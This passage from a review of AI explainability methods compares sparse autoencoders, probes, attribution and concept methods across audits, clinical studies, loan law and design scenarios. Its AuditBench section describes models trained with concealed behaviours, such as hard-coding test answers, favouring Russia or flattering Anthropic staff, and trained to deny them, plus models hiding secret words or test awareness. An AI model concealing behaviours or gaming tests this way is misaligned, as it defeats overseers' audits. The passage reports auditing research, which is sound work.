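| Autoencoder component chosen by its name | 0.695 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 |
| Gradient × input | 0.246 |

Difference in means takes the average activations for passages with the concept, subtracts the average for passages without it, and uses the result as the concept's direction. A linear probe is a linear classifier of the kind TCAV uses. Both methods are therefore closely related to TCAV, and both did much better than the sparse autoencoder, even though the concepts came from the autoencoder's own list of names.

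Those names seem to cause much of the autoencoder's deficit. When Wu and colleagues ignored them and picked the component that best matched the labelled examples, the autoencoder's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words did almost as well, which suggests that many of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone.

The poor results for feature attribution are less informative than they look. A score far below 0.5 means a method tended to rank the passages the wrong way round. Reversing the gradient × input rankings would turn 0.246 into 0.754, which is higher than the score of the autoencoder component chosen by name. The attributions also explained an extra classifier that Wu and colleagues had trained on the activations, not the language model's own output. Adebayo and colleagues cite a fairer test from 2021, in which Bastings and others planted shortcuts in text classifiers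 and found that the most effective attribution method depended on the task and the shortcut.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a front page. The comparison simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. Adding sparse autoencoders to the options gave no meaningful improvement, even when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other.

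In one of their examples, a component named for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64. An auditor who trusted the name would miss most of what the component was supposed to detect.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attribute the problem to how the components are named rather than to the components themselves. They matched components to tags that people had put on their online forum posts, such as "baseball". They then tested the new names by turning up each component and checking whether the model wrote about that topic. This often worked about as well as a common form of fine-tuning, though not as well as asking the model to write about the topic. The experiment was about controlling a model, not finding its faults, but it shows that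 a more careful naming method can produce names that match what the components do.

### Can sparse autoencoders find the unexpected?

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) accepts most of the negative results but argues that they come from the wrong kind of task. In the detection tests, researchers started with a concept and looked for it. An autoencoder is at a disadvantage there because its reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. It is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it can supply a list of candidate concepts.

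Researchers wanted to know what makes people click on news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on headlines, selected the components that predicted clicks and turned the names of those components into hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than rival methods, including asking a language model, and people rated them as more helpful. In another project, researchers applied the same approach to human ratings of chatbot answers, which developers use as training data. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers, a fault that a model trained on the ratings could easily learn.

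A misleading name does less harm in this kind of work. For example, if a component suggests that surprise attracts clicks, researchers can label the headlines for surprise directly and check whether the surprising ones get more clicks. If the component was unreliable, the hypothesis will fail this test.

The results of Kantamneni and colleagues partly support this defence. In a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's, they noticed that a useful component responded mainly to punctuation. This led them to discover that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, which is a spurious signal. They then showed that an ordinary probe, run over 2.8 million words and word fragments, would also have pointed to punctuation.

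Something similar happened with a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. An autoencoder component that seemed to respond to bad grammar conflicted with many of the labels, and a majority vote of three language models later suggested that 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe also flagged many of the bad labels. In both cases, Kantamneni and colleagues found the fault with the autoencoder and tried the simple method afterwards, when they already knew what it should find. They take these cases as evidence that simple methods are enough, but although the simple method could have found each fault, the cases don't show that anyone using it would have noticed.

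### Looking for hidden behaviour

A fairer test of discovery is to hide a fault and see which tools help someone find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and faking solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test results into the code. The models also learned not to admit to these behaviours.

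The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Another successful tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When it wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed.

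Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. They did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation, where components related to regulation and criticism of government raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs. But several other tools led to 14 or 15 successes on the same model. With the model that faked its programming solutions, the autoencoder produced a relevant component, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up.

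The sparse autoencoder tool showed components from only 50 general prompts, so it might have missed a behaviour that appears only in certain conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the clues. Even so, the study tested the discovery of unknown faults, the use Peng and colleagues recommend for autoencoders, and found that methods that required fewer resources worked better.

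None of these comparisons for language models included training-data influence, which would be a natural tool for tracing faulty behavior to the training data behind it. Adebayo and colleagues cite work from 2020 that used influence functions to show that a language model depended on quirks of its training data, but the researchers already knew about those quirks.

### Faults that nobody planted

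Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise on their own, because a small amount of extra training leaves obvious traces. In a model trained to keep a word secret, that word may be active even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an investigator only has to look for what doesn't belong. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied odd behaviours that nobody had planted.

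In one case, the researchers gave the model Gemma 3 a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, for example by saying 2 to 9. The names "max" and "min" had misled Gemma, since it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

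An AI agent ran thousands of investigations like this, each with 5 to 15 edited prompts. Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test interpretability tools. They showed another model, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behaviour, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. Opus could also consult a sparse autoencoder or one of two newer tools that describe activations in ordinary language.

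None of the tools improved the predictions. This held for a second target model and when models from OpenAI and Google made the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One of the newer tools produced an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

Peng and colleagues could reply that this is again a test of known concepts, since the claim already names the suspected cause. Karvonen and colleagues anticipate this kind of reply. They examined four published cases in which one of the newer tools had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are few, and none involved a sparse autoencoder, but they suggest that a tool for discovery should find causes that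 a language model wouldn't guess without it.

A full investigation with edited prompts costs about one or two dollars, so a developer who can run the model has little reason to predict the effect of an edit instead of trying it. Interpretability tools would be most valuable where no simple edit can answer the question, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answer. In such cases, it is also hard to check whether the tool is right.

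## How the right choice depends on the audience

An engineer can often test a suspected cause by editing the input and running the model again, but a birdwatcher, a doctor or a person refused a loan usually can't, so they depend on whatever explanation the developer chose to show them.

The right choice could depend on the audience in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, each audience has its own best family of explanations, such as feature scores for engineers and prototypes for the public. In the weak sense, audiences differ in the words they understand and the amount of detail they will tolerate, whichever family the explanation comes from. A developer needs several explanation methods if the strong version is true, but only several ways of presenting the same explanation if the weak one is.

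### What users of a bird app preferred

For the Merlin study, Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of the app for about an hour each. They chose people with a wide range of knowledge, from beginners to people who work with birds or build AI systems. Each participant saw three real identifications by the app. One was correct, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might make, and one was a mistake that a person wouldn't make. The researchers then showed participants mock-up explanations of each identification in four forms: a heatmap, similar training photos, a list of weighted concepts, and matched prototypes.

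Fourteen of the 20 people named prototypes as a favourite. They liked seeing the relevant parts of their own photo marked and matched, which resembled the way they thought about birds. Heatmaps divided opinion most. Some people found them intuitive, but ten complained that they were too coarse, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Everyone could understand the similar photos, but eight people found them uninformative because they don't show which features the AI used. Yet in the mushroom experiment, similar photos improved people's decisions more than heatmaps or concepts did.

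Participants liked concept-based explanations because birders teach one another this way, but several found labels such as "white body" too general and wanted birders' own terms, such as "wingbar". Four participants, three of whom knew little about AI, found the format overwhelming. The numbers were unclear even to a participant who works with AI, who asked, "Is 1.7 good?"

Kim and colleagues list who made each comment, so we can count the answers by background:

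| Background | Participants | Named prototypes as a favourite | Found concepts overwhelming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little knowledge of AI | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Some knowledge of AI | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Uses or studies AI daily | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| New to birds | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Some knowledge of birds | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Expert on birds | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Most people in every group counted prototypes among their favourites. The groups are tiny, but if each audience had its own best family, we might expect the favourite to change somewhere in the table. Background made more difference to what people wanted to use explanations for. Fourteen participants, spanning every level of AI knowledge, hoped to learn to identify birds themselves. Only three, all AI experts, wanted to use explanations to send corrections to the developers.

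The study recorded people's preferences but didn't measure whether any explanation made them more accurate. The researchers had no access to Merlin's models, so they designed the explanations themselves. Prototypes from real models are messier, and Davoodi and colleagues found that people often don't see a resemblance between a prototype and its match. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation would make people believe a wrong identification, and two others asked whether the explanations would reflect how the app really identified birds.

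### Does personality matter?

Besides differing in knowledge, users differ in how much they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call "need for cognition". Someone with a high need for cognition might get more out of a detailed explanation, in which case an app could choose explanations to suit each user's personality.

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each accept or reject eight loan applications. One group had no help, and another saw only the AI's prediction, with its confidence and accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar applications, feature scores, a rule or a counterfactual. Among people who saw explanations, those with a high need for cognition were no more accurate than the others and reported about the same mental effort.

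The type of explanation had no statistically significant effect on accuracy under the study's strict threshold. Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature scores, but counterfactuals were associated with higher accuracy in a later exploratory analysis. If that result holds up, the explanation people find easiest to understand isn't always the one that helps them most.

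In *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, also by Cau and Spano (2025), people could choose whether to open an explanation while screening job applicants. The experiment compared four types of explanation and measured two kinds of curiosity. Neither the type of explanation nor any personality trait significantly affected accuracy or how often people followed wrong advice. People who asked for help were less confident, and people with a high need for cognition were more confident.

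One later result does suggest that personality matters. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) combined data from 242 participants in the two experiments and compared feature scores for the case at hand with general summaries of the model, such as rules. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature scores made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy its answer, but people with a high need for cognition more likely to. This may be because people who enjoy thinking are better at finding reasons to believe a wrong answer.

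This finding rests on only 133 decisions, with p = 0.041. The effect sizes are also unclear. According to the text, copying fell from about 28% to 11% in the first group and rose from 17% to 24% in the second. The regression table implies much higher rates for the hiring task, where copying fell from 81% to 62% in the first group and rose from 67% to 80% in the second. The directions match, but this is too little evidence to justify giving users a personality test before choosing their explanation.

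### What doctors want

Doctors usually know a lot about the decision and much less about AI, so they are a good test of how expertise changes what people need from an explanation. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) is a case study that followed the development of a system that estimates the risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers first showed clinicians the predictions without explanations, to find out what they would ask. The clinicians wanted to compare the system's assessment with their own, although the developers had expected questions about how the system worked internally.

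The developers wanted to show clinicians which snippets of the video carried the most risk, so that they could rewatch them and decide whether they agreed. This is a form of feature attribution in which the features are video snippets. It suits clinicians because they can judge the snippets for themselves, which a member of the public probably couldn't do.

Clinicians in the workshops and pilot study for *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) also found explanations of single cases helpful, particularly when the highlighted features matched what they already knew. But some found LIME's charts confusing and too slow for a busy clinic, especially when they had to work out how several features had combined to produce a diagnosis. Regulators showed little interest in single cases and mainly wanted to know whether clinicians could use the explanations safely and effectively, which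 can't be judged from a heatmap or prototype.

Clinicians don't all prefer the same family of explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of medical images. In two, clinicians considered concepts more clinically relevant than gradient-based heatmaps. In another, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases. Radiologists reading prostate scans rated every method poorly. In the largest study, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of feature attribution.

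Outside imaging, the results are just as mixed. *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025) turned the output of LIME and of counterfactual methods into written arguments. A very small group of medical users found the arguments based on feature attribution more plausible and easier to understand. But no clinician ranked explanations based on attention weights first in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), a survey that compared four methods. A preference for one feature-based method therefore doesn't carry over to another, even though attention weights and LIME's scores are both usually shown by highlighting words in the input.

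### Where preference and performance part

Doctors can like an explanation that doesn't make them more accurate. Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two found a benefit, two found harm, and the other two found no effect or mixed effects. In the study where clinicians preferred SHAP, they accepted 86% of the wrong predictions that the researchers had deliberately included.

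Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. The physicians rated a box drawn around the relevant area, combined with a written report, highest for ease of understanding, completeness, speed and applicability. But across all the explanation methods tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses by the AI.

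Doctors may also misjudge how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists whose understanding of six types of output often differed from how well they thought they understood them. In another study, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations. The extra detail made the explanations harder to understand and the diagnoses less accurate, but had no significant effect on trust.

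In the review, 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions reported an improvement, but some of the improvement comes from the AI's answers and not from the explanations. For example, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once SmoothGrad heatmaps were added. Ud Din and colleagues count this as a positive result, but the gain from adding the heatmaps was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians used an accurate AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts, they didn't change their diagnoses at all.

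Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts are associated with better decisions as well as better opinions in several studies, whereas feature attribution is more often linked to better opinions alone. This fits some of the results for the public, but it is a shaky basis for choosing a family:

- The evidence is unbalanced. The review includes 37 studies of feature attribution, 11 of examples and six of concepts, and most studies didn't compare the families on the same task.
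- The review counts counterfactuals as examples, and they account for half of the methods in that group. Only a few of the studies tested prototypes. In one of these, explanations increased doctors' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.
- A study where examples raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9% also included features designed to stop doctors from accepting the AI's answer too readily, so the examples may not deserve all the credit.
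- Nearly two thirds of the studies involved ten clinicians or fewer.

### What the law requires

People affected by a decision often have no say in which explanation they get, and they may never see the AI system. In *Information That Matters* (2024), a study of what such people want to know, participants asked their own questions about two systems, one that predicts employment and one used in the care of older people, and received spoken answers. In practice, the law determines part of what affected people are told.

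In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons, or to say that the applicant can request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful, and that the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

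Feature attribution fits this duty well, because the columns of a loan model already have names and the lender can list the ones with the most negative scores. But the lender still has to choose a baseline, and the commentary accepts more than one. It describes two methods for lenders that use a scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other with the average for all applicants. These can give different reasons, as in this invented case:

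| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 28 | 40 |
| Debt | 10 | 24 | 22 |
| Credit history | 30 | 32 | 45 |

The applicant loses most on debt (14 points) and then income (8) compared with people who just passed, but most on income (20) and then credit history (15) compared with all applicants, with debt last. When a model adds up points, these gaps are the applicant's Shapley values with the signs reversed, using the chosen group as the baseline. So two lenders that choose different groups could use the same model, follow the rule and give the same person different main reasons.

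A prototype alone doesn't satisfy the American rule. "Your application resembles one that ended in default" doesn't identify which factors counted, and if the prototype is a real customer's application, it could also reveal private information. A concept such as "unstable income" could be a valid reason if the model computes its answer from that concept, as a bottleneck model without leakage does. If the lender has only attached that name to a pattern inside a black box, the reason may not accurately describe what the model scored. The same requirement applies to post hoc feature scores, so naming a column isn't enough if the model didn't rely on it.

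Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data.

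The court said that handing over a complex formula, or describing every step of the computation, would not meet this requirement. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer can see.

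The court's suggestion is close to a counterfactual, which is outside the three families. Feature scores can help describe which data mattered, but Bilodeau and colleagues' results show why SHAP values are a poor substitute for changing the data and rerunning the model. A list of concepts could help make the procedure understandable if the model really uses them. A similar case would probably need an explanation of what made it similar and how that affected the score.

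Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when a company or public body bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including many used for credit, recruitment and education. The explanations must cover the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the data protection rule on automated decisions, it can apply even when a person makes the final choice.

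Under the AI Act, adopted in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define and govern high-risk systems. A delay could also postpone the practical effect of Article 86, which depends on the high-risk classification.

Any of the three families could help describe the main elements of a decision under Article 86, but none can describe the AI's role in the procedure, because that information isn't in the model. For example, a rejected job applicant might need to know whether a recruiter read their application or only saw the AI's ranking.

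### Different families or different wording?

The legal duties give the strong version some support, because a lender can't replace the reasons required in the United States with examples of typical borrowers. But these duties differ mainly in the question the explanation must answer. An American and an Austrian applicant with the same education, vocabulary and patience are still legally entitled to different information. Similarly, regulators and doctors want different things largely because regulators approve systems and doctors treat patients. Developers need explanations that help them find faults, whatever they would prefer as users of an app.

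*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) comes close to the strong version with a table that matches methods to audiences. It assigns gradient-based feature attribution, LIME and SHAP to developers and auditors; sparse autoencoders to developers; and counterfactuals to auditors, people who use a model's output in their work, and people affected by it. The table doesn't include prototypes. The paper presents these matches as starting points, not firm recommendations.

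Dhar and colleagues' own example departs from the table. In it, a doctor must decide whether to act on a prediction that a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within 30 days. The table suggests counterfactuals for the group that includes doctors, but they choose SHAP because the doctor needs to know what drove this prediction and the hospital has little money for computing. The doctor is unfamiliar with SHAP, so Dhar and colleagues change how the result is presented. They therefore choose the method based on the task and the budget and adapt only the presentation to the audience, much as the weak version would predict.

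*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system designed to adapt a single explanation to several audiences. It takes the SHAP values for a prediction of diabetes or stroke and writes separate versions for patients, clinicians and data scientists. One language model plans each text, another writes it and a third checks it. The patient version leaves out the numbers and gives more prominence to features the patient could change, such as body mass index. On average, these features move up by 0.62 places in the list, while features the patient can't change, such as age, move down by 0.31.

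Three AI judges ranked the texts of 14 systems and system variants for each audience. XstrAI came first for clinicians and patients, although the judges often disagreed about the clinicians' texts. For data scientists, it came behind two systems that simply told a language model who the reader was. Versions tailored to one audience did badly for the others. For example, XstrAI's patient version scored well below average for data scientists.

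These results suggest that wording matters a lot even when the evidence stays the same, but AI judges can't show how real patients would react. The human test had only 15 participants, five from each audience. On a five-point scale, clinicians rated their version 4.3 for usefulness and 4.1 for trust, while lay people in the patient group rated theirs 3.5 and 3.0. Each group saw only its own version, and nobody saw prototype-based or concept-based explanations, so the test doesn't show whether either would have suited the patient group better.

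Rewording can also make an explanation less accurate. Musicco and colleagues used a language model to check whether each text correctly conveyed which features had raised the predicted risk and which had lowered it. The clinicians' and data scientists' versions scored 1.00, but the patients' version scored only 0.70. In one early draft for a patient, the system listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the model's score. The checking stage caught that mistake, but the patients' version scored 0.70 even after checking.

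## Choosing or combining methods for an application

The right explanation depends on the task, but developers usually have to choose one before any real user has seen the product. Researchers have proposed several procedures for choosing, which are good at ruling out unsuitable methods but mostly leave the choice between features, examples and concepts to the developer's judgement.

### Starting from the user's question

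*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) presents AI Explainability 360, a free IBM toolkit with eight explanation methods and a decision tree for choosing between them. Developers first decide whether users need one fixed explanation or a dialogue, and whether to explain the data or the model. Next, they decide whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, and whether to do it post hoc. For a post hoc explanation of one prediction, they then choose between "features" and "samples", meaning examples. The tree has no rule for making that choice and no separate branch for concepts.

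Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, built a bank of typical user questions, used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM, and matched each type of question to explanation methods. For example, a user who asks how to get a different result needs a counterfactual. But feature scores and prototypes both answer the question "Why did I get this result?", so the bank doesn't help a developer choose between them. The methods also don't include concept-based explanations.

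Users' questions can be more specific than these categories. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) describes a team building a model to predict which hospital patients are at risk of events such as unplanned admissions. The team asked nine doctors and research nurses what they would want to know about the model, why, and what a good answer would look like. The process has three more steps: sort the questions into categories, match the most important categories to explanation methods, and improve the design until it meets the users' needs.

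The nine participants came up with 54 questions. One of them asked for a patient's main risk factors, which suggests feature scores, and what had worked for patients with the same risk profile, which suggests examples. But what worked is partly a medical question, so examples of patients the model treats as similar might not answer it. Participants' experience with AI affected the number and range of their questions, so a developer who relies on users' questions may overlook the needs of people who know little about AI.

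Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model choose the explanation method while the product is in use. In their design for medical imaging, the user types a question, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies it and calls one of four explanation methods. Users who know which method they want can still select it directly. Users don't have to learn what Grad-CAM is, but a vague "Why?" still fits several methods, so the system might have to ask what the user is trying to do. Vlases and Morrison have not tested the design on users and leave a comparison with an ordinary menu to future research.

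*Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes building explanations in layers instead of choosing one for everybody. A technical explanation comes first, experts then help refine it, and a language model puts the result into plain words for the public. This helps with presentation, but the developer still has to choose the underlying technical explanation.

### Testing with simulated users

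User studies are slow and expensive, so most of them compare only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) trained a separate machine learning model to stand in for the user.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether SHAP scores help people predict the effect of raising a feature. The developer collects many cases, each with an input, the model's output and the SHAP scores, then raises the feature in each case and reruns the model to find the true effect. The simulated user learns to predict this effect from the information in each case. Its accuracy on new cases shows how well someone could predict the effect from the explanation if they had learned to read it properly.

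Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones on this task and on a debugging task. In the debugging task, users had to say whether a dataset contained a particular error: for some high earners, someone had replaced missing ages with the average age. Twenty people tried each explanation on each task. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

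| Explanation | Effect of raising a feature: simulated users | Effect of raising a feature: people | Error in the data: simulated users | Error in the data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best explanation for one task and a poor one for the other. A simulation of users predicted both results, so a developer could have used it to drop SHAP from a study of the first task before recruiting participants. However, LIME, SHAP and GAM explanations are all feature-based, so the experiment doesn't show that simulated users can help developers choose between feature-based, prototype-based and concept-based explanations.

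A good result in the simulation is also less informative than a bad one. With LIME on the first task, the simulated users got nearly every answer right, while people got fewer than 70% right. Simulated users also lack human biases, so they can't show whether an explanation would persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that results from simulated users matched those of an earlier fraud detection study, in which three explanation methods gave similar results. The earlier study was too small to detect modest differences, so the match only weakly supports the approach.

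### Practical limits

Practical limits often eliminate a family of methods before anyone compares the quality of the explanations. A developer who uses a model through a paid API usually can't see its activations, which rules out TCAV and most gradient-based heatmaps. A hospital that isn't allowed to show one patient's scans to another can't use nearest-neighbour explanations in a public app.

| Limit | Feature attribution | Prototypes and other examples | Concepts |
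|---|---|---|---|
| Type of data | Works on any data, but is clearest when the parts have names, like columns or words | Suits pictures and other cases that people can compare quickly | Suits tasks where people can name the properties that matter |
| Concept labels | None | None | A few dozen examples per concept for TCAV; labels throughout the training data for an ordinary bottleneck model |
| Retraining | None | None for nearest neighbours; a new model for ProtoPNet | None for TCAV; a new model for a bottleneck |
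| Privacy | Can show only the user's own data | May reveal somebody else's data | Can show only names and scores |
| Computing cost | One backward pass for a gradient; often thousands of runs per case for LIME or SHAP | Low for each case once the encodings are stored; high for training a new network | Low for each case with a bottleneck; repeated tests for TCAV |

Developers can work around some of these limits. They can generate prototypes instead of showing real patients, or use an image generator to illustrate concepts that nobody has labelled, but each workaround adds another model that could be wrong.

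### Reasons for a refused loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application. The applicant wants to know why, and what they could do to get approved. They know their own finances but probably nothing about AI. The data is a table with named columns, and the bank can't show the applicant other customers' applications. American law also requires the bank to give specific reasons. These conditions favor feature attribution for the reasons and a counterfactual for the advice.

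The earlier points-system example shows why the applicant needs both. That applicant had 20 points for income, 10 for debt and 30 for credit history, and debt was the main reason for the refusal when the lender compared them with people who just passed. Suppose the pass mark is 80. If the applicant reduced their debt enough to earn 24 points, the average for people who just passed, their total would be 74. They would also need to raise their income score from 20 to 26 to pass.

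Arya and colleagues recommend CEM for this applicant. This method searches for the few features that are enough to produce the refusal, and for what would have to be absent for the refusal to stand. The bank should then check the explanation by running the model again. Setting a listed feature to its baseline value should raise the score, and making the suggested changes should reverse the decision. The applicant should also be able to make those changes, so they shouldn't include a lower age. A simple points system gives reasons that are exact relative to the chosen baseline, which is a good argument for using one if it is accurate enough.

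Other people at the bank need different explanations of the same model. Arya and colleagues suggest that a loan officer checking an approval should see similar applicants the bank also approved, selected by ProtoDash. An executive who wants to know whether the model is generally reasonable would get a simpler model trained to imitate the original. If past loan officers wrote down their reasons, the bank could train a model to produce both a decision and a reason in the terms those officers used.

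These suggestions are sensible but come from an imagined scenario. In Cau and Spano's experiment with loan applications, the type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, so the bank should test whether similar cases help its loan officers.

### An aid for judging skin lesions

A dermatologist looking at a photo of a dark patch of skin wants to know whether the patch is malignant and whether to believe the model's answer. Dermatologists already describe skin with terms such as "plaque" and "scale", so a concept bottleneck model seems a natural choice. This means training a new model with concept labels, which is feasible because a suitable dataset exists. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) used photos labelled with 48 clinical concepts and kept the 22 that appeared at least 50 times.

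The model was 88.5% accurate on its test photos. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology used it to diagnose ten photos each, of either melanoma or a harmless growth called seborrhoeic keratosis. The model correctly diagnosed 70% of these photos. All participants saw the concept scores and could change them with sliders, which updated the model's diagnosis. Half also saw heatmaps.

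Doctors with heatmaps diagnosed 81.7% of the photos correctly, compared with 75% for those without. Each group had six doctors, and the difference of only four photos out of 60 wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). If doctors generally vary as much as these did, a study would need about 25 doctors in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The sliders were more disappointing. In the original simulations by Koh and colleagues, replacing wrong concepts with correct ones made bottleneck models more accurate. When doctors used the sliders to change the concept scores, the concepts mostly became more accurate but the diagnoses did not. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. The model seemed to weight the concepts differently than the doctors did.

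Furby and colleagues argue that the sliders helped doctors avoid trusting the model too much. Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis for 65.6% of the photos where they changed a concept, and for 81.8% of the rest. But doctors may have changed concepts because they already doubted the diagnosis. Doctors who used the sliders were also about as accurate overall as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%).

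On this evidence, a developer could reasonably choose a bottleneck model with a short list of clinical concepts and add a heatmap to show where the model found each one. Training the second part of the model on true concepts would be sensible, since that version was the most accurate in Koh and colleagues' simulation once every concept was correct.

The developer should then compare three groups of dermatologists: one with only the model's diagnosis, one with concepts, and one with concepts and heatmaps. Furby and colleagues had no group without explanations, so their results can't establish whether concepts help. The developer should also count missed melanomas separately, because missing a melanoma does more harm than mistaking a harmless growth for cancer.

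### An audit of a language model

Suppose a company wants to use a language model to shortlist job applicants, and a technically expert auditor suspects that it marks people down for mentioning a career break. The auditor may only be able to send the model prompts and probably can't see its training data, which would rule out explanations based on influential training cases. It may be best to use none of the three families, because the auditor can test the suspicion directly.

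An auditor could prepare 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break, and run both versions through the model. Suppose the model rejects only the version with the break in 30 pairs, and only the version without it in 6. If the break made no difference, the 36 disagreements should be split about equally, and a split this uneven in either direction would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. The auditor can repeat the test with different wording to check that the model is responding to the break itself.

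Explanations can still supplement this test. If the model unexpectedly rejects a strong applicant, word scores might suggest a phrase to remove before running the model again. If the auditor can read the model's activations, a linear probe for "career break" could find other applications where the concept is active. The auditor shouldn't treat the model's own written reason, such as "lacks recent experience", as evidence of what caused the rejection.

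In *AuditBench*, the most successful tool made the model continue many kinds of text outside its usual chat format, so a search for unsuspected faults is better started with that tool than with a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder could supply extra ideas if the auditor tests each one with edited prompts. Even with the best tool, the investigating agent missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of runs, so an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

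### Methods that combine families

A developer may be able to combine the three families. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which draw on all of them. The method works on a trained image classifier without changing it, and in the paper's experiments each neuron in a chosen layer counts as a concept.

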